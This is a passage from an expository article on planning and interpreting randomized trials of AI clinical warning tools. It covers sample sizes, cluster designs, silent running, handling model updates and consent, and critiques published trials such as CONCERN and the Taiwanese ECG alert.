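The Kenyan figure is based on six deaths among some 9,300 patients. With so few deaths, the true rate is uncertain, and the trial might need anywhere from 250,000 to 1.5 million patients per arm. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, enrolling 1.1 million patients (550,000 per arm) would take about 26 years. The model cost four US cents per consultation, so using it for an arm of 550,000 would cost only $22,000. Most of the money would go on enrolling patients and finding out what happened to them.

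A trial's statistical power depends more on the number of deaths than on the number of patients. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, quote a formula for the number of deaths a trial has to observe. Without clustering, it is 2.8² × (1+θ)² / (1−θ)², where θ is the hazard ratio. To detect a 20% reduction (θ = 0.8), a trial needs 635 deaths, whether they occur among 18,000 hospital patients or 1.1 million clinic patients.

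### The design effect

All these figures assume that investigators randomize patients one at a time. With cluster randomization, they assign whole groups, such as wards or clinicians, to the trial arms. Patients on one ward share the same staff and often have similar illnesses, so the hundredth patient from a ward adds less information than the first patient from a new one. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If each cluster has m patients, the number of patients has to be multiplied by the design effect:

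> Design effect = 1 + (m−1)ρ

The next table applies this to the trial that would otherwise need 12,100 patients per arm, with an invented ρ of 0.01.

| Patients per cluster | Design effect | Patients per arm | Clusters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 14,400 | 722 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 24,200 | 242 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 133,400 | 133 |
| 10,000 | 100.99 | 1,226,000 | 123 |

A correlation of 0.01 between patients in the same ward doubles the number of patients a trial needs when each ward contributes 100. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that the number of clusters usually matters more than their size. Here the investigators need at least 122 clusters per arm. With only 50 hospitals per arm, they could not reach 80% power however many patients they enrolled.

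Rutterford and colleagues point out that the simple design effect is too small if some clusters are much bigger than others. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests checking the power by simulation for rare outcomes, such as death in primary care.

### The plan for the Kenyan trial

The primary outcome in Agweyu and colleagues' trial was treatment failure within 14 days, not death. They expected treatment failure in 2% of patients under usual care and hoped to halve that to 1%. They randomized clinicians and assumed a design effect of 1.5, 80% power and a 10% loss to follow-up. Their target was 9,000 patients, about 90 for each of 100 clinicians, which with that design effect implies a ρ of about 0.006.

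The simple formula gives 2,313 patients per arm, or 4,626 in all. Multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 0.9 to allow for the losses raises the total to about 7,700. The target of 9,000 therefore left some margin, and the same formula gives it a power of about 86%.

Halving treatment failure was an ambitious goal for a tool that comments on a clinician's notes. Detecting a 20% reduction, from 2% to 1.6%, would have required about 58,000 patients. The optimistic assumption was the size of the effect. The event rate under usual care was 2.0%, as planned, although Agweyu and colleagues say that their event rate was lower than anticipated.

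Simulations run after the initial results suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death or hospitalization would take more than 100,000 patients, and the investigators decided not to extend the trial. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston explains that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own. Better clinical reasoning may therefore change few outcomes.

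### Enrolling sicker patients

The most direct way to shrink a trial is to enrol patients who are more likely to die. The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) calls this prognostic enrichment. Its example is a treatment that halves mortality, from 10% to 5% in one population and from 1% to 0.5% in another. By the formula, a trial needs about 430 patients per arm in the high-risk population and about 4,700 in the low-risk one.

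In the CONSENSUS trial, investigators gave the drug enalapril or a placebo to people with very severe heart failure. Within six months, 44% of the placebo group had died. The drug cut mortality by 40%, and 253 patients were enough to show it. Later trials in less ill people needed 2,000 to 4,000 patients each, and even then had to use composite outcomes because so few died early.

The result of a trial that enrolls only the sickest patients may not apply to anyone else. Enalapril's relative effect was larger in the sickest patients, so assuming the same percentage for milder cases would have overstated the benefit. A warning model could instead have a smaller effect in the sickest patients, because staff already watch them closely and may learn little from an alert, and because some of them will die whatever anyone does. A trial confined to them could miss a benefit among patients who look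 well but are about to deteriorate.

### Randomizing only the patients the model flags

Investigators can also run the model on everyone but randomize only the patients it flags. Suppose a model flags 10% of hospital patients. Of these, 16% die under usual care and 12% die when staff see the alert, while 3% of the other patients die either way. Mortality across the hospital then falls from 4.3% to 3.9%. A trial of all patients would need about 38,500 per arm, while a trial of only the flagged patients would need fewer than 1,200. Investigators would still have to run the model on about 23,500 people to find enough flagged patients for both arms.

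The saving is so large because including patients who cannot benefit reduces the average effect. The FDA calculates that if a treatment works in only a quarter of patients, a trial of everyone needs 16 times as many patients as a trial of that quarter. The average effect is a quarter as large, and the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

Enrolling only flagged patients also changes what a trial measures. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the effect of an intervention in flagged patients from the effect of using the model across a whole population. Such a trial would miss any deaths among unflagged patients that occurred because nurses were busy with alerts.

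A hospital that wants to replace an old warning score can also narrow the trial by randomizing only the patients on whom the old and new scores disagree. Patients on whom they agree should get the same care with either score. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes this design, in which everyone gets both tests. To plan such a trial, investigators have to estimate how accurate both tests are, how common the condition is, and how treatment affects people with correct and incorrect results. A wrong guess about any of these can leave the trial too small.

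### Counting more kinds of event

Counting hospitalizations as well as deaths gives a trial more events. In Kenya, 31 of the patients analysed died or went to hospital. Detecting a 20% reduction in this combined outcome would require about 106,000 patients per arm, instead of 550,000 for deaths alone. But hospitalizations outnumbered deaths by more than four to one, so the result would mostly reflect hospitalizations.

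The more kinds of events a composite outcome includes, the less we can learn from it about deaths. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed if a patient died, returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care, had a missed diagnosis or received an inappropriate prescription. At most six of the 196 failures were deaths.

### Stopping early

In a sequential trial, investigators analyse the data at planned points and stop if the answer is already clear. This can spare patients a harmful treatment, as when the CAST investigators stopped two heart drugs early. But each extra analysis adds another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced analyses, each at the 5% level, the overall risk is about 14%. Investigators therefore set stricter thresholds for the early analyses, and a trial that runs to the end needs slightly more patients than one with a single analysis.

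Stopping early for benefit also tends to exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the true fall is from 4.3% to 3.6%, and investigators check the results after 3,000 patients per arm, stopping only if the p-value is below 0.001. To stop, they would need to see a difference of at least 1.65 percentage points, more than twice the true one. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* adds that such trials lose years of follow-up that could have revealed harms, and can discourage others from repeating them.

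### Using data from other trials

Pooled, five trials with 2,500 patients per arm have enough patients to detect the fall from 4.3% to 3.6%. Each trial alone has only 25% power, so most would probably report no significant difference. Hickey and colleagues mention this kind of pooling as an argument for running small trials when a large one is impossible. But the trials have to be similar enough to combine. If they test five different models, and staff respond to each differently, the average effect may not match the effect of any one model. The average will also be too favourable if investigators publish only their successes.

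In a Bayesian analysis, investigators express earlier evidence as a prior distribution, a range of possible effects with a probability for each, and update it with data from the new trial. If they count an earlier trial of 4,000 patients per arm at half weight, they can enrol about 2,000 fewer per arm. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), which summarizes a draft guidance, calls for investigators to specify and justify the prior in advance. If the earlier trial overestimated the effect, the new estimate will include part of that error.

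Nercessian and colleagues propose a design called BRIDGE for models that developers keep updating. When the new version flags the same kind of patient as the old one, investigators reuse the old trial's results, and they mainly enrol new patients whom only the new version flags. In simulated breast screening trials, this cut enrolment by 46.6%. The saving depends on how far the models agree. An earlier sepsis model had also picked out 64.8% of the patients that a later one placed in the riskiest 5%, but the overlap was 2.5% for two breast models trained to predict different things. The design also assumes that patients, treatments and outcome definitions have stayed the same, and that staff follow both versions equally. That last assumption is doubtful if staff have learned to ignore the old version because of its false alarms.

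### Why small successes overstate the effect

A small trial can reach significance only if the observed difference is large. When the true difference is modest, the small trials that reach significance are therefore mostly those in which chance exaggerated the difference, a bias known as the winner's curse. The table shows this effect for a true fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, or 0.70 percentage points.

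| Patients per arm | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average difference in significant trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 25% | 1.08 points | 1.41 points |
| 8,000 | 62% | 0.60 points | 0.89 points |
| 12,100 | 80% | 0.49 points | 0.79 points |
| 24,000 | 98% | 0.35 points | 0.71 points |

In a trial with 2,500 patients per arm, every statistically significant result in favour of the model overstates the benefit by at least half, and on average these results are double the true benefit. The exaggeration almost disappears with 24,000 patients per arm.

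Medical trials often have low power. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database of systematic reviews and estimated that their median power to detect the true effect was 13%. At that power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Most investigators aim for 80% or 90% power to detect the effect they hope for, but most treatments turn out to do less, so Van Zwet and colleagues do not attribute the low power to poor planning.

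An exaggerated first result can also lead investigators to make the next trial too small. In an example from *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), a small trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.65, so investigators plan a second one with 500 patients. The true ratio is 0.92, and the second trial fails. By the formula for deaths, detecting a ratio of 0.65 takes about 174 deaths, and detecting 0.92 takes about 4,500.

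The same doubt applies to the Taiwanese trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a barely significant result from about 8,000 patients per arm. Van Zwet and colleagues found that such results typically overstate the effect by a factor of about 1.7, though they acknowledge that an average over many different treatments is a crude guide to any one of them. If that factor applied here, the alert would reduce deaths by about 10% instead of 17%, and confirming that would take some 33,000 patients per arm. A repeat trial planned from the published death rates would enrol about 12,000 per arm and, with the smaller effect, have a 39% chance of success.

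## How to assign patients and run the trial

The sample-size formula assumes that only one of the two groups gets model-guided care. That is hard to arrange on a hospital ward, where the same nurses look after both groups and can't forget what they learned from the model's alerts when treating the other. Investigators can instead randomize clinicians, wards, hospitals or periods of time, but each has drawbacks.

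To compare them, imagine a hospital with 20 wards that admits 20,000 adults a year, each for six days. Under usual care, 40 in every 1,000 die within 30 days, and a new ward alert would reduce that to 34.

### Randomizing patients or clinicians

Randomizing individual patients requires the fewest patients, about 15,500 per arm, and the hospital could enrol that many in 19 months. Randomizing thousands of patients separately also makes the two groups very likely to be similar.

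The risk is contamination, where the comparison group gets some of the intervention. Nurses may learn from the alerts which early signs matter and start to look for them in every patient. If comparison patients get a third of the benefit this way, their deaths fall to 38 per 1,000. The trial then needs 34,000 patients per arm, and enrolment takes nearly three and a half years.

When both groups share nurses, an alert can also look better than it is. If the alert saves six lives per 1,000 patients but draws nurses away from the comparison group, causing one extra death per 1,000 there, the trial will show seven fewer deaths per 1,000 with the alert instead of six.

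Investigators can randomize clinicians instead, as they did in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. A clinician who learns from the model then uses that knowledge only on patients in the model-guided group. This works well in a clinic where one person handles the whole visit, but it would fail in the invented hospital. If a patient has six nurses during a stay, and half of all nurses see the alerts, only one patient in 64 will be cared for entirely by nurses who don't see them. Nurses who see the alerts could also tell the others about them when they change shifts.

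### Randomizing wards or hospitals

Rossetti and colleagues randomized wards in the CONCERN trial because clinicians move around a hospital. Their 2021 protocol, which covers 86 wards in four hospitals, is still a useful model for a ward trial. To guard against contamination, they left the score column off the patient list on comparison wards, and anyone who added it by hand would see only grey icons.

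Wards differ in size and mortality, however. Those in the protocol had between 38 and 270 admissions a month, and between 12 and 49 deaths per 10,000 inpatient days. If two of the invented hospital's 20 wards take most of the dying patients, a simple random draw has a 47% chance of putting both in the same group. Investigators can prevent this by pairing wards of similar size and mortality, then tossing a coin within each pair.

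Patients also change wards. So many did in the trial reported in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) that the investigators gave up their planned ward-level analysis and analysed each patient's hospital stay instead. A sensible rule is to count patients in the group of the ward that first admits them, even if they later move. That rule won't help if bed managers trust the alert and send the sickest patients to the wards that have it, so investigators should check that patients in the two groups were equally ill on arrival.

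The invented hospital could not run a ward trial alone. With the correlation of 0.01 used earlier for the design effect, the trial would need at least 155 wards per arm, no matter how many patients each ward admitted.

Randomizing whole hospitals also prevents contamination through staff who work on several wards, such as an emergency team that answers calls from the whole hospital. But the invented hospital then counts as only one randomized unit, and the trial needs many others. A strike or a new intensive care unit at one hospital can change the death rate for thousands of patients in one arm. Hospitals in the comparison group may also lose interest or buy a similar product.

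### Randomizing periods of time

A hospital can also switch a model on and off at random and compare patients seen with it to patients seen without it in the same building. EDITH, the British mammography trial, switches by clinic day. This suits mammography because a radiologist reads each image once, and using the software one day doesn't affect anyone's care the next.

Ward patients stay too long for a trial to switch the AI on or off each day. If the invented hospital switched at random each week, five patients in seven would still be there when the next week began, and some would get both kinds of care. With four-week periods, fewer than one in five would still be there when the next period began. Nurses would still remember in the "off" periods what they had learned in the "on" periods.

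In a stepped wedge trial, wards switch on the model in random order and keep it on. The table shows how the invented hospital might do this. The last row gives the death rate if the alert has no effect and mortality is falling for other reasons.

| Wards | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Usual care | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 6–10 | Usual care | Usual care | Alert | Alert | Alert |
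| 11–15 | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Alert | Alert |
| 16–20 | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Alert |
| Deaths per 1,000 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 36 |

The average death rate is 39 per 1,000 under usual care and 37 with the alert, so a useless alert seems to save two lives per 1,000. This is because most of the alert periods came later, when fewer patients were dying anyway. Analysts have to compare wards with and without the alert in the same period, which they can't do in periods 1 and 5. They can adjust for the trend with a statistical model, but the adjustment may fail if, for example, a bad winter affects some wards much more than others.

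Managers like the stepped wedge design because every ward eventually gets the model and the trainers can work through a few wards at a time. It makes sense when a hospital has already decided to install the software. Otherwise I would choose two parallel groups of wards, or of hospitals if many staff work across wards, because a stepped wedge trial ends with no comparison group left to reveal late harm.

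### Silent running

The hospital should first run the model silently, so that it makes predictions on current patients but the staff treating them don't see the results. *The silent trial* shows why, using a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent running, no better than guessing. The infants' ages and the side of the affected kidney were distributed differently than in the original data, and the image format had changed. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

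Running the model silently for three months at the invented hospital would cover 5,000 admissions and about 200 deaths, enough to estimate an AUC of 0.80 to within about 0.04. Investigators should also check how often data arrive late or not at all, and whether the model does worse for some groups of patients. The most important check for saving lives is whether staff had already identified the patients the model flagged. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer compared the model's output with what clinicians found in the patients.

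The review also found no formal guidelines for silent trials. An international project called CANAIRI is now writing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that American ethics boards can usually give silent trials a faster review, although a board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

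### Setting the threshold and training staff

Data from silent running also help investigators choose the alert threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that used silent running to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

The invented hospital has about 330 patients on an average day. If the alert flags the riskiest 3%, nurses have about ten extra patients to examine, which takes a little over three hours at 20 minutes each. Flagging 10% would take 11 hours. Investigators can use the silent data to count how many more of the patients who died would have been flagged at 10%, then decide whether the extra work is worthwhile. They should fix the threshold before the trial begins, because choosing it after seeing who died would let chance influence the choice.

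Staff on the model-guided wards need training before the alert goes live. If the training also covers general signs of deterioration, staff on the comparison wards should get that part too. Otherwise, the trial will measure the combined effect of the training and the alert.

The whole arrangement is worth trying on one or two wards first. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare such early live studies to the first trials of a new drug, which check safety in small numbers of people. A ward pilot may show that nurses misunderstand the alert's colours or that the pop-up blocks a prescription, though it can't show whether the alert saves lives.

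### Registration and the protocol

Before enrolling anyone, investigators should register the trial publicly and publish a protocol with the primary outcome, the sample size and the planned analysis. They will probably have to change something later. Rossetti and colleagues kept their outcomes and eligibility rules but dropped the data from before the intervention and the ward-level analysis, and they published each change with a reason. Readers need a plan written before the results to judge whether such changes were reasonable.

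### Going live and keeping a log

On the first day of the trial, the software should show output only to staff in the model-guided group. The researchers also need to know if it stops working. In CONCERN, an automatic check emailed the team if any kind of data wasn't arriving in its usual volume. The few times an hourly score failed to appear, the researchers ran the predictions by hand.

The investigators counted only a missing score as a performance error. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) uses a broader definition that also includes wrong predictions and a fall in accuracy. The broader definition is better for patients because a green icon beside a deteriorating patient could do more harm than no icon.

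The log should record what the model showed, who saw it and when, and what they did next. If the trial finds no benefit, researchers can use the log to help work out why. At the invented hospital, they might find that nurses opened only three alerts in ten.

The model should also run on the comparison wards with its alerts hidden from staff, as the CONCERN protocol planned. Investigators can then compare flagged patients whose alerts were shown with similar patients whose alerts were hidden. They should use only the first flag in each stay, because an alert may affect the patient's later scores. If a nurse responds by measuring blood pressure more often, a system like CONCERN, which detects frequent measurement, may raise the score again.

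### Follow-up, safety monitoring and stopping rules

Investigators cannot blind nurses, who will know whether they receive alerts, but they can blind the people who collect and judge outcomes to the patient's group. This matters little for deaths recorded in a registry, but more when someone must judge whether a transfer to intensive care was planned, because a person who believes in the software could unconsciously favour it.

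While the trial runs, only an independent data monitoring committee should see deaths by group. If the investigators or the company saw that the alert was doing badly, they might change the threshold or retrain the nurses. Under the 2020 guidelines, investigators should state whether the committee is independent, who will see interim results and who can end the trial. In an AI trial, the committee also needs reports of software failures and a rule for switching off the display at once if the scores are wrong.

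Stopping rules can be stricter for benefit than for harm, because stopping early for benefit risks exaggerating it, while continuing with a harmful alert leads to more deaths. Halfway through the invented trial, each arm would have 7,750 patients, with about 310 deaths under usual care. The committee might stop for harm if the model-guided group had about 50 more deaths (p = 0.05), but require about 75 fewer to stop for benefit (p = 0.001). These thresholds ignore clustering.

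CONCERN is a poor example of how to plan interim analyses and stopping guidelines. Rossetti marks both as not applicable, although deaths in hospital were a primary outcome. An advisory board did ask for an early check, but the check was meant to confirm the model's performance.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

The hypothetical trial would take about three years from silent running to publication, even without delays. By then, the language model being tested could have several successors. Investigators have four ways to deal with this.

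| Option | What the result applies to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | The version tested | Hospitals may no longer be able to buy it |
| Allow specified updates | The model together with its update rules | The result doesn't cover larger changes |
| Test the service | The supplier's service during the trial | A good version can hide a bad one |
| Run a platform trial | Each model that enrols enough patients | The trial is expensive to set up and run |

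The CONCERN investigators first planned to release a new version of the software every three months, because they feared that nurses might change how they kept records once it was using them to make predictions. After the early check at the first site, they saw no need for an update and used version 1.5 throughout, which made the result much easier to interpret.

Freezing a commercial language model requires the supplier's cooperation. Ko and colleagues note that companies often update such models without publishing what has changed. The same model can also behave differently on a company's website than through a direct connection to the hospital's software, because the website may add hidden instructions or a web search. Investigators need a contract that keeps one release available until the last patient has finished the trial.

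A model version frozen for a trial may be obsolete by the time the result appears, but the result can still be useful. The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same patients, without showing staff the output, and measure how much their flags overlap. As in the BRIDGE design, the old result probably still applies to patients whom both versions flag at about the same time, provided that staff see the same display.

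Updates specified in advance suit a risk model that needs occasional correction. The protocol might allow recalibration whenever observed deaths differ from predicted deaths by more than 20%, if the new version first passes a week-long test in which clinicians don't see its output. For a language model that a supplier changes every few months, it is often more realistic to test the service as it changes, but investigators should still log each version's dates so they can tell the safety committee if deaths rise after an update.

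In a platform trial, several interventions share one comparison group, and investigators can add or drop interventions during the trial. The British RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way. Three separate trials of ward alerts like the invented one would need 93,000 patients in total, while a platform with three alerts and one usual-care group would need 62,000. If a model joins in the second year, investigators should compare it only with usual-care patients from then on, because mortality may have changed.

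A platform trial is harder to run with software than with drugs, because each new model has to work with the hospital's records and staff have to learn another display. I think it would suit language models best, since one comment box in the record system can show advice from any of them. Once the trial has shown that one model saves lives, that model should replace usual care as the comparison.

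### Consent

Requiring consent from every patient would badly distort the invented trial. If a tenth of patients are too ill to consent and a fifth of those die, they account for half of all deaths. A trial without them would miss the people a ward alert is most likely to help. Relatives can sometimes consent for them, but finding a relative takes time that a deteriorating patient may not have.

In the United States, an ethics board can waive individual consent if the study adds no more than minimal risk, the investigators could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm patients' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, investigators must give patients information about the study afterwards. Other countries have different rules. There is a good case for a waiver when an alert only prompts a nurse to check on someone, but not when a model might lead doctors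 to withhold intensive care.

Patients on a randomized ward can't avoid the alert, but they can learn from posters and leaflets about the trial and how to keep their data out of it. Nurses and doctors are participants too, because the log records their behaviour. If they think managers will use the log to discipline them, they may click on every alert, so the protocol should forbid that use.

### Fairness to the comparison group

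A trial is fair to both groups when informed experts are uncertain which care is better, a condition known as equipoise. A high AUC does not end that uncertainty, because an accurate alert can still do harm or fail to help. Good trials might end it if they showed that a similar alert reduced deaths in similar hospitals. Investigators who already know that a model saves lives shouldn't make some wards wait for it, and if they don't know, the wards that wait are not clearly losing anything. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of stepped wedge trials, that the design is fairer because every ward eventually gets the model.

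When the software runs on comparison wards with its predictions hidden from staff, it may mark a patient as likely to die. I don't think investigators have to tell staff about every such prediction, since the trial exists to find out whether telling them helps. But they should tell staff about established facts, such as a dangerous potassium result that nobody has opened.

Most ward alerts should have to show a benefit, because they add work and cost. A non-inferiority trial is the right choice when the old method is known to work and the new one has another clear advantage, such as saving staff time. The margin, or how much worse the new method is allowed to be, has to be small when the outcome is death. Allowing five extra deaths per 1,000 patients would mean accepting up to 100 more deaths a year at the invented hospital, and ruling out an increase that large takes about 24,000 patients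 per arm. Reducing the margin to two per 1,000 raises the number to about 150,000 per arm.

### Reporting standards

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's line that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done." Three checklists apply this principle to medical AI.

| Checklist | Covers | AI-specific items |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in live care | 17 |
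| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Trial protocols | 15 |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of finished trials | 14 |

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI have similar requirements. Investigators must identify the model's version, describe its input and output, and explain how they handle poor or missing data. They must also state what skills users need, how the output affects decisions, how they look for errors, and whether others can access the software. DECIDE-AI focuses on safety, how people use the system, and whether it is ready for a larger trial.

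None of the three guidelines fully settles how to handle a model that changes. The experts behind SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI left out systems that keep learning during use, because in 2020 they knew of no real examples in health care. The experts behind DECIDE-AI had mixed opinions about changing a system during a study, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*.

These AI versions extend general checklists that changed in 2025. In *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, Moher, Boutron and colleagues describe a new section on open science, covering registration, access to the protocol and data sharing, and a new item on involving patients and the public. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* also puts more emphasis on harms. Moher and colleagues plan to ask the developers of existing extensions to align them with the new checklists,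 and they want fewer extensions because authors already face 262 reporting guidelines. For now, investigators should use the 2025 checklists together with the AI items from 2020.

Only nine of the 74 reports on language models that Ko and colleagues reviewed cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine fully reported 64% of the applicable checklist items, compared with 47% for the others. None of the 72 reports that should have explained how investigators handled poor-quality input did so fully. Part of the problem is that the checklist suits a blurred scan better than a patient's vague message to a chatbot. Ko and colleagues want an extension that also requires investigators to report the system prompt, the settings, the date of use and the means of access, which investigators can already include in a protocol.

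## What trials of warning systems have found

Few randomized trials of warning systems have counted deaths. Rossetti and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found only 41 randomized trials of machine learning in all of health care, none of which met every CONSORT-AI standard. Taj and colleagues found nine live studies in internal medicine, six of them randomized. According to them, only one of the six, the Taiwanese trial of an ECG alert, had death as its primary outcome. Three nonrandomized studies in their review also reported fewer deaths. Their review omits CONCERN, a larger randomized trial with death as a primary outcome, which appeared in a journal in April 2025, a year before their search ended.

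The Taiwanese trial and CONCERN both reported fewer deaths, while several other trials found no difference.

### The Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert

The Taiwanese trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 physicians, with about 8,000 patients in each group. Roughly 290 patients (3.6%) died with the alert and 345 (4.3%) without it. A few more deaths in the alert group would have made the result statistically non-significant.

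Most of the benefit was among patients whose ECGs the model flagged as high-risk, where the hazard ratio was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.90). This concentration supports the trial's result, although Taj and colleagues mention it as a limit on the evidence. Physicians got warnings only about flagged patients, so a benefit spread evenly across all patients would have been harder to explain. The investigators had also planned this analysis in advance.

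With only 39 physicians, a few unusually good doctors in one arm could produce a difference of this size if the trial randomized physicians rather than patients. It probably randomized patients, because the only clusters in Taj and colleagues' review are care teams and clinical shifts, and the same research group randomized patients in a similar trial. In that case each physician treated patients in both arms, and seeing alerts for some patients may have changed how they treated the others, which would make the alert look less effective than it was.

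Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that it is still unclear how the alert lowered mortality. One of its secondary results is hard to believe. Among flagged patients, 0.2% died of heart disease with the alert and 2.4% without it, a hazard ratio of 0.07. If about 800 patients in each arm were flagged, that is about two deaths against 19. Few treatments in cardiology prevent close to 93% of cardiac deaths, and the wide confidence interval, from 0.01 to 0.56, means the estimate is very imprecise.

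Deciding whether a death was cardiac also takes judgement, and the five authors who reviewed the medical records are among 13 who may benefit financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. This financial interest is much less of a concern when counting deaths from any cause.

The model is not specific to heart disease either, since flagged patients in the comparison group also died more often of cancer and sepsis. A physician who got the message may have found an infection, changed a drug or visited more often, and any of these could have helped. Other researchers would need the developers' cooperation to repeat the trial with the same model because its weights are proprietary.

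### CONCERN

Rossetti and colleagues randomized 74 hospital units, 37 to each arm, in four American hospitals. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays. Staff on the units assigned to CONCERN saw its coloured icons, but the hospitals did not change their procedures for deteriorating patients.

The main result was a 35.6% lower hazard, or "instantaneous risk", of death with CONCERN among patients who were still in hospital. The raw counts were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with CONCERN (5.5 per 1,000) and 265 in 27,869 stays without it (9.5 per 1,000). NEJM Journal Watch describes this as one death prevented for every 250 patients.

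Deaths per stay were 42% lower on the CONCERN units, while the hazard, or the risk of dying at any given moment of a stay, was 36% lower. The hazard fell by less because patients there also went home sooner and so had less time to die in hospital. Rossetti and colleagues report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but their length-of-stay ratio of 0.914 means they were 8.6% shorter.

These counts leave out many of the deaths. The analysis followed each patient only until the first of several events.

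| First event | With CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (5.5 per 1,000) | 265 (9.5 per 1,000) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (15.3) | 377 (13.5) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (44.2) | 1,578 (56.6) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (3.7) | 128 (4.6) |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 (931) | 25,521 (916) |
| All stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |

The counts for the five events add up to the number of stays, so each stay appears only once. A patient who developed sepsis and died of it a week later counts as a case of sepsis, not as a death. The death rate in the trial's 2021 plan works out at about 22 deaths per 1,000 patients, but this analysis counted only seven.

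The missing deaths could change the result considerably. If a fifth of the patients with sepsis or an unplanned transfer later died in hospital, and half of those with a cardiac arrest, each group would have about 455 more deaths. The totals would be 636 and 720, or 19.3 and 25.8 per 1,000 stays, and the reduction would be 25% instead of 42%. The real figure could be higher or lower.

Intensive care transfers rose by a quarter after adjustment (hazard ratio 1.25). This is consistent with staff acting on the icons, and earlier intensive care may well have saved lives. The extra transfers also took some patients out of the death count, because anyone who died after a transfer was counted as a transfer. That cannot explain the whole fall in deaths, since there were four fewer deaths per 1,000 stays but only 1.8 more transfers.

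The investigators also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only order at any time before their first event. If red icons led to more of these orders after admission, the exclusion removed extra deaths from the CONCERN group.

By chance, the usual-care arm had 12 of the 21 intensive care units, where more patients die than in other units. Its patients also had slightly more chronic illness. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both differences, but they cannot tell from that adjustment whether one intensive care unit took sicker patients than another.

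The confidence interval, from 0.53 to 0.78, also looks too narrow. Rossetti and colleagues say they allowed for clustering, yet the interval is almost exactly what the usual formula gives for 446 deaths among individually randomized patients. With about 820 stays per unit, a correlation of only 0.001 between patients on the same unit would widen it to between 0.50 and 0.83, and a correlation of 0.01 to between 0.36 and 1.14, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

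It seems most likely that the alert had a real benefit, but a smaller one than reported. The reported effect would mean that an icon nobody had to act on prevented more than a third of the deaths counted. Some benefit is plausible because the icon showed doctors that a nurse was worried, perhaps many hours before the patient's blood pressure fell, and staff shortages during the pandemic may have left more problems for an alert to catch. But the exclusions and the counting of first events could both have made the alert look more effective than it was, and nobody counted deaths after discharge.

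### Four trials without a benefit

The University of Virginia tested a display called CoMET on an 85-bed ward for cardiology and heart surgery. Every 15 minutes, the software used heart-monitor signals, blood tests and vital signs to estimate how far each patient's risk of deterioration had risen. Under the protocol, the investigators randomized groups of about four rooms and drew new assignments every two months (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*). The guidelines suggested that nurses assess a patient whose score rose by two or more points within three hours, but did not require any response. A nurse could expect to see such a rise about once in three shifts.

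Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) studied 10,422 visits in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. They found no difference between the groups in the primary outcome, which was the number of hours free of serious deterioration in the first 21 days, with death counting as zero hours.

However, staff undermined the comparison by moving 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display. Keim-Malpass and colleagues say that sicker patients tended to end up in the display beds. The analysis stopped following patients when they moved, so if a patient in an ordinary bed got worse and a nurse moved them to a display bed, any later cardiac arrest was not counted in the usual-care group. This could have hidden a benefit of the display. The protocol had allowed for 11% of patients dropping out, but dropout does little damage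 only if it is random, and these moves depended on how ill the patients were.

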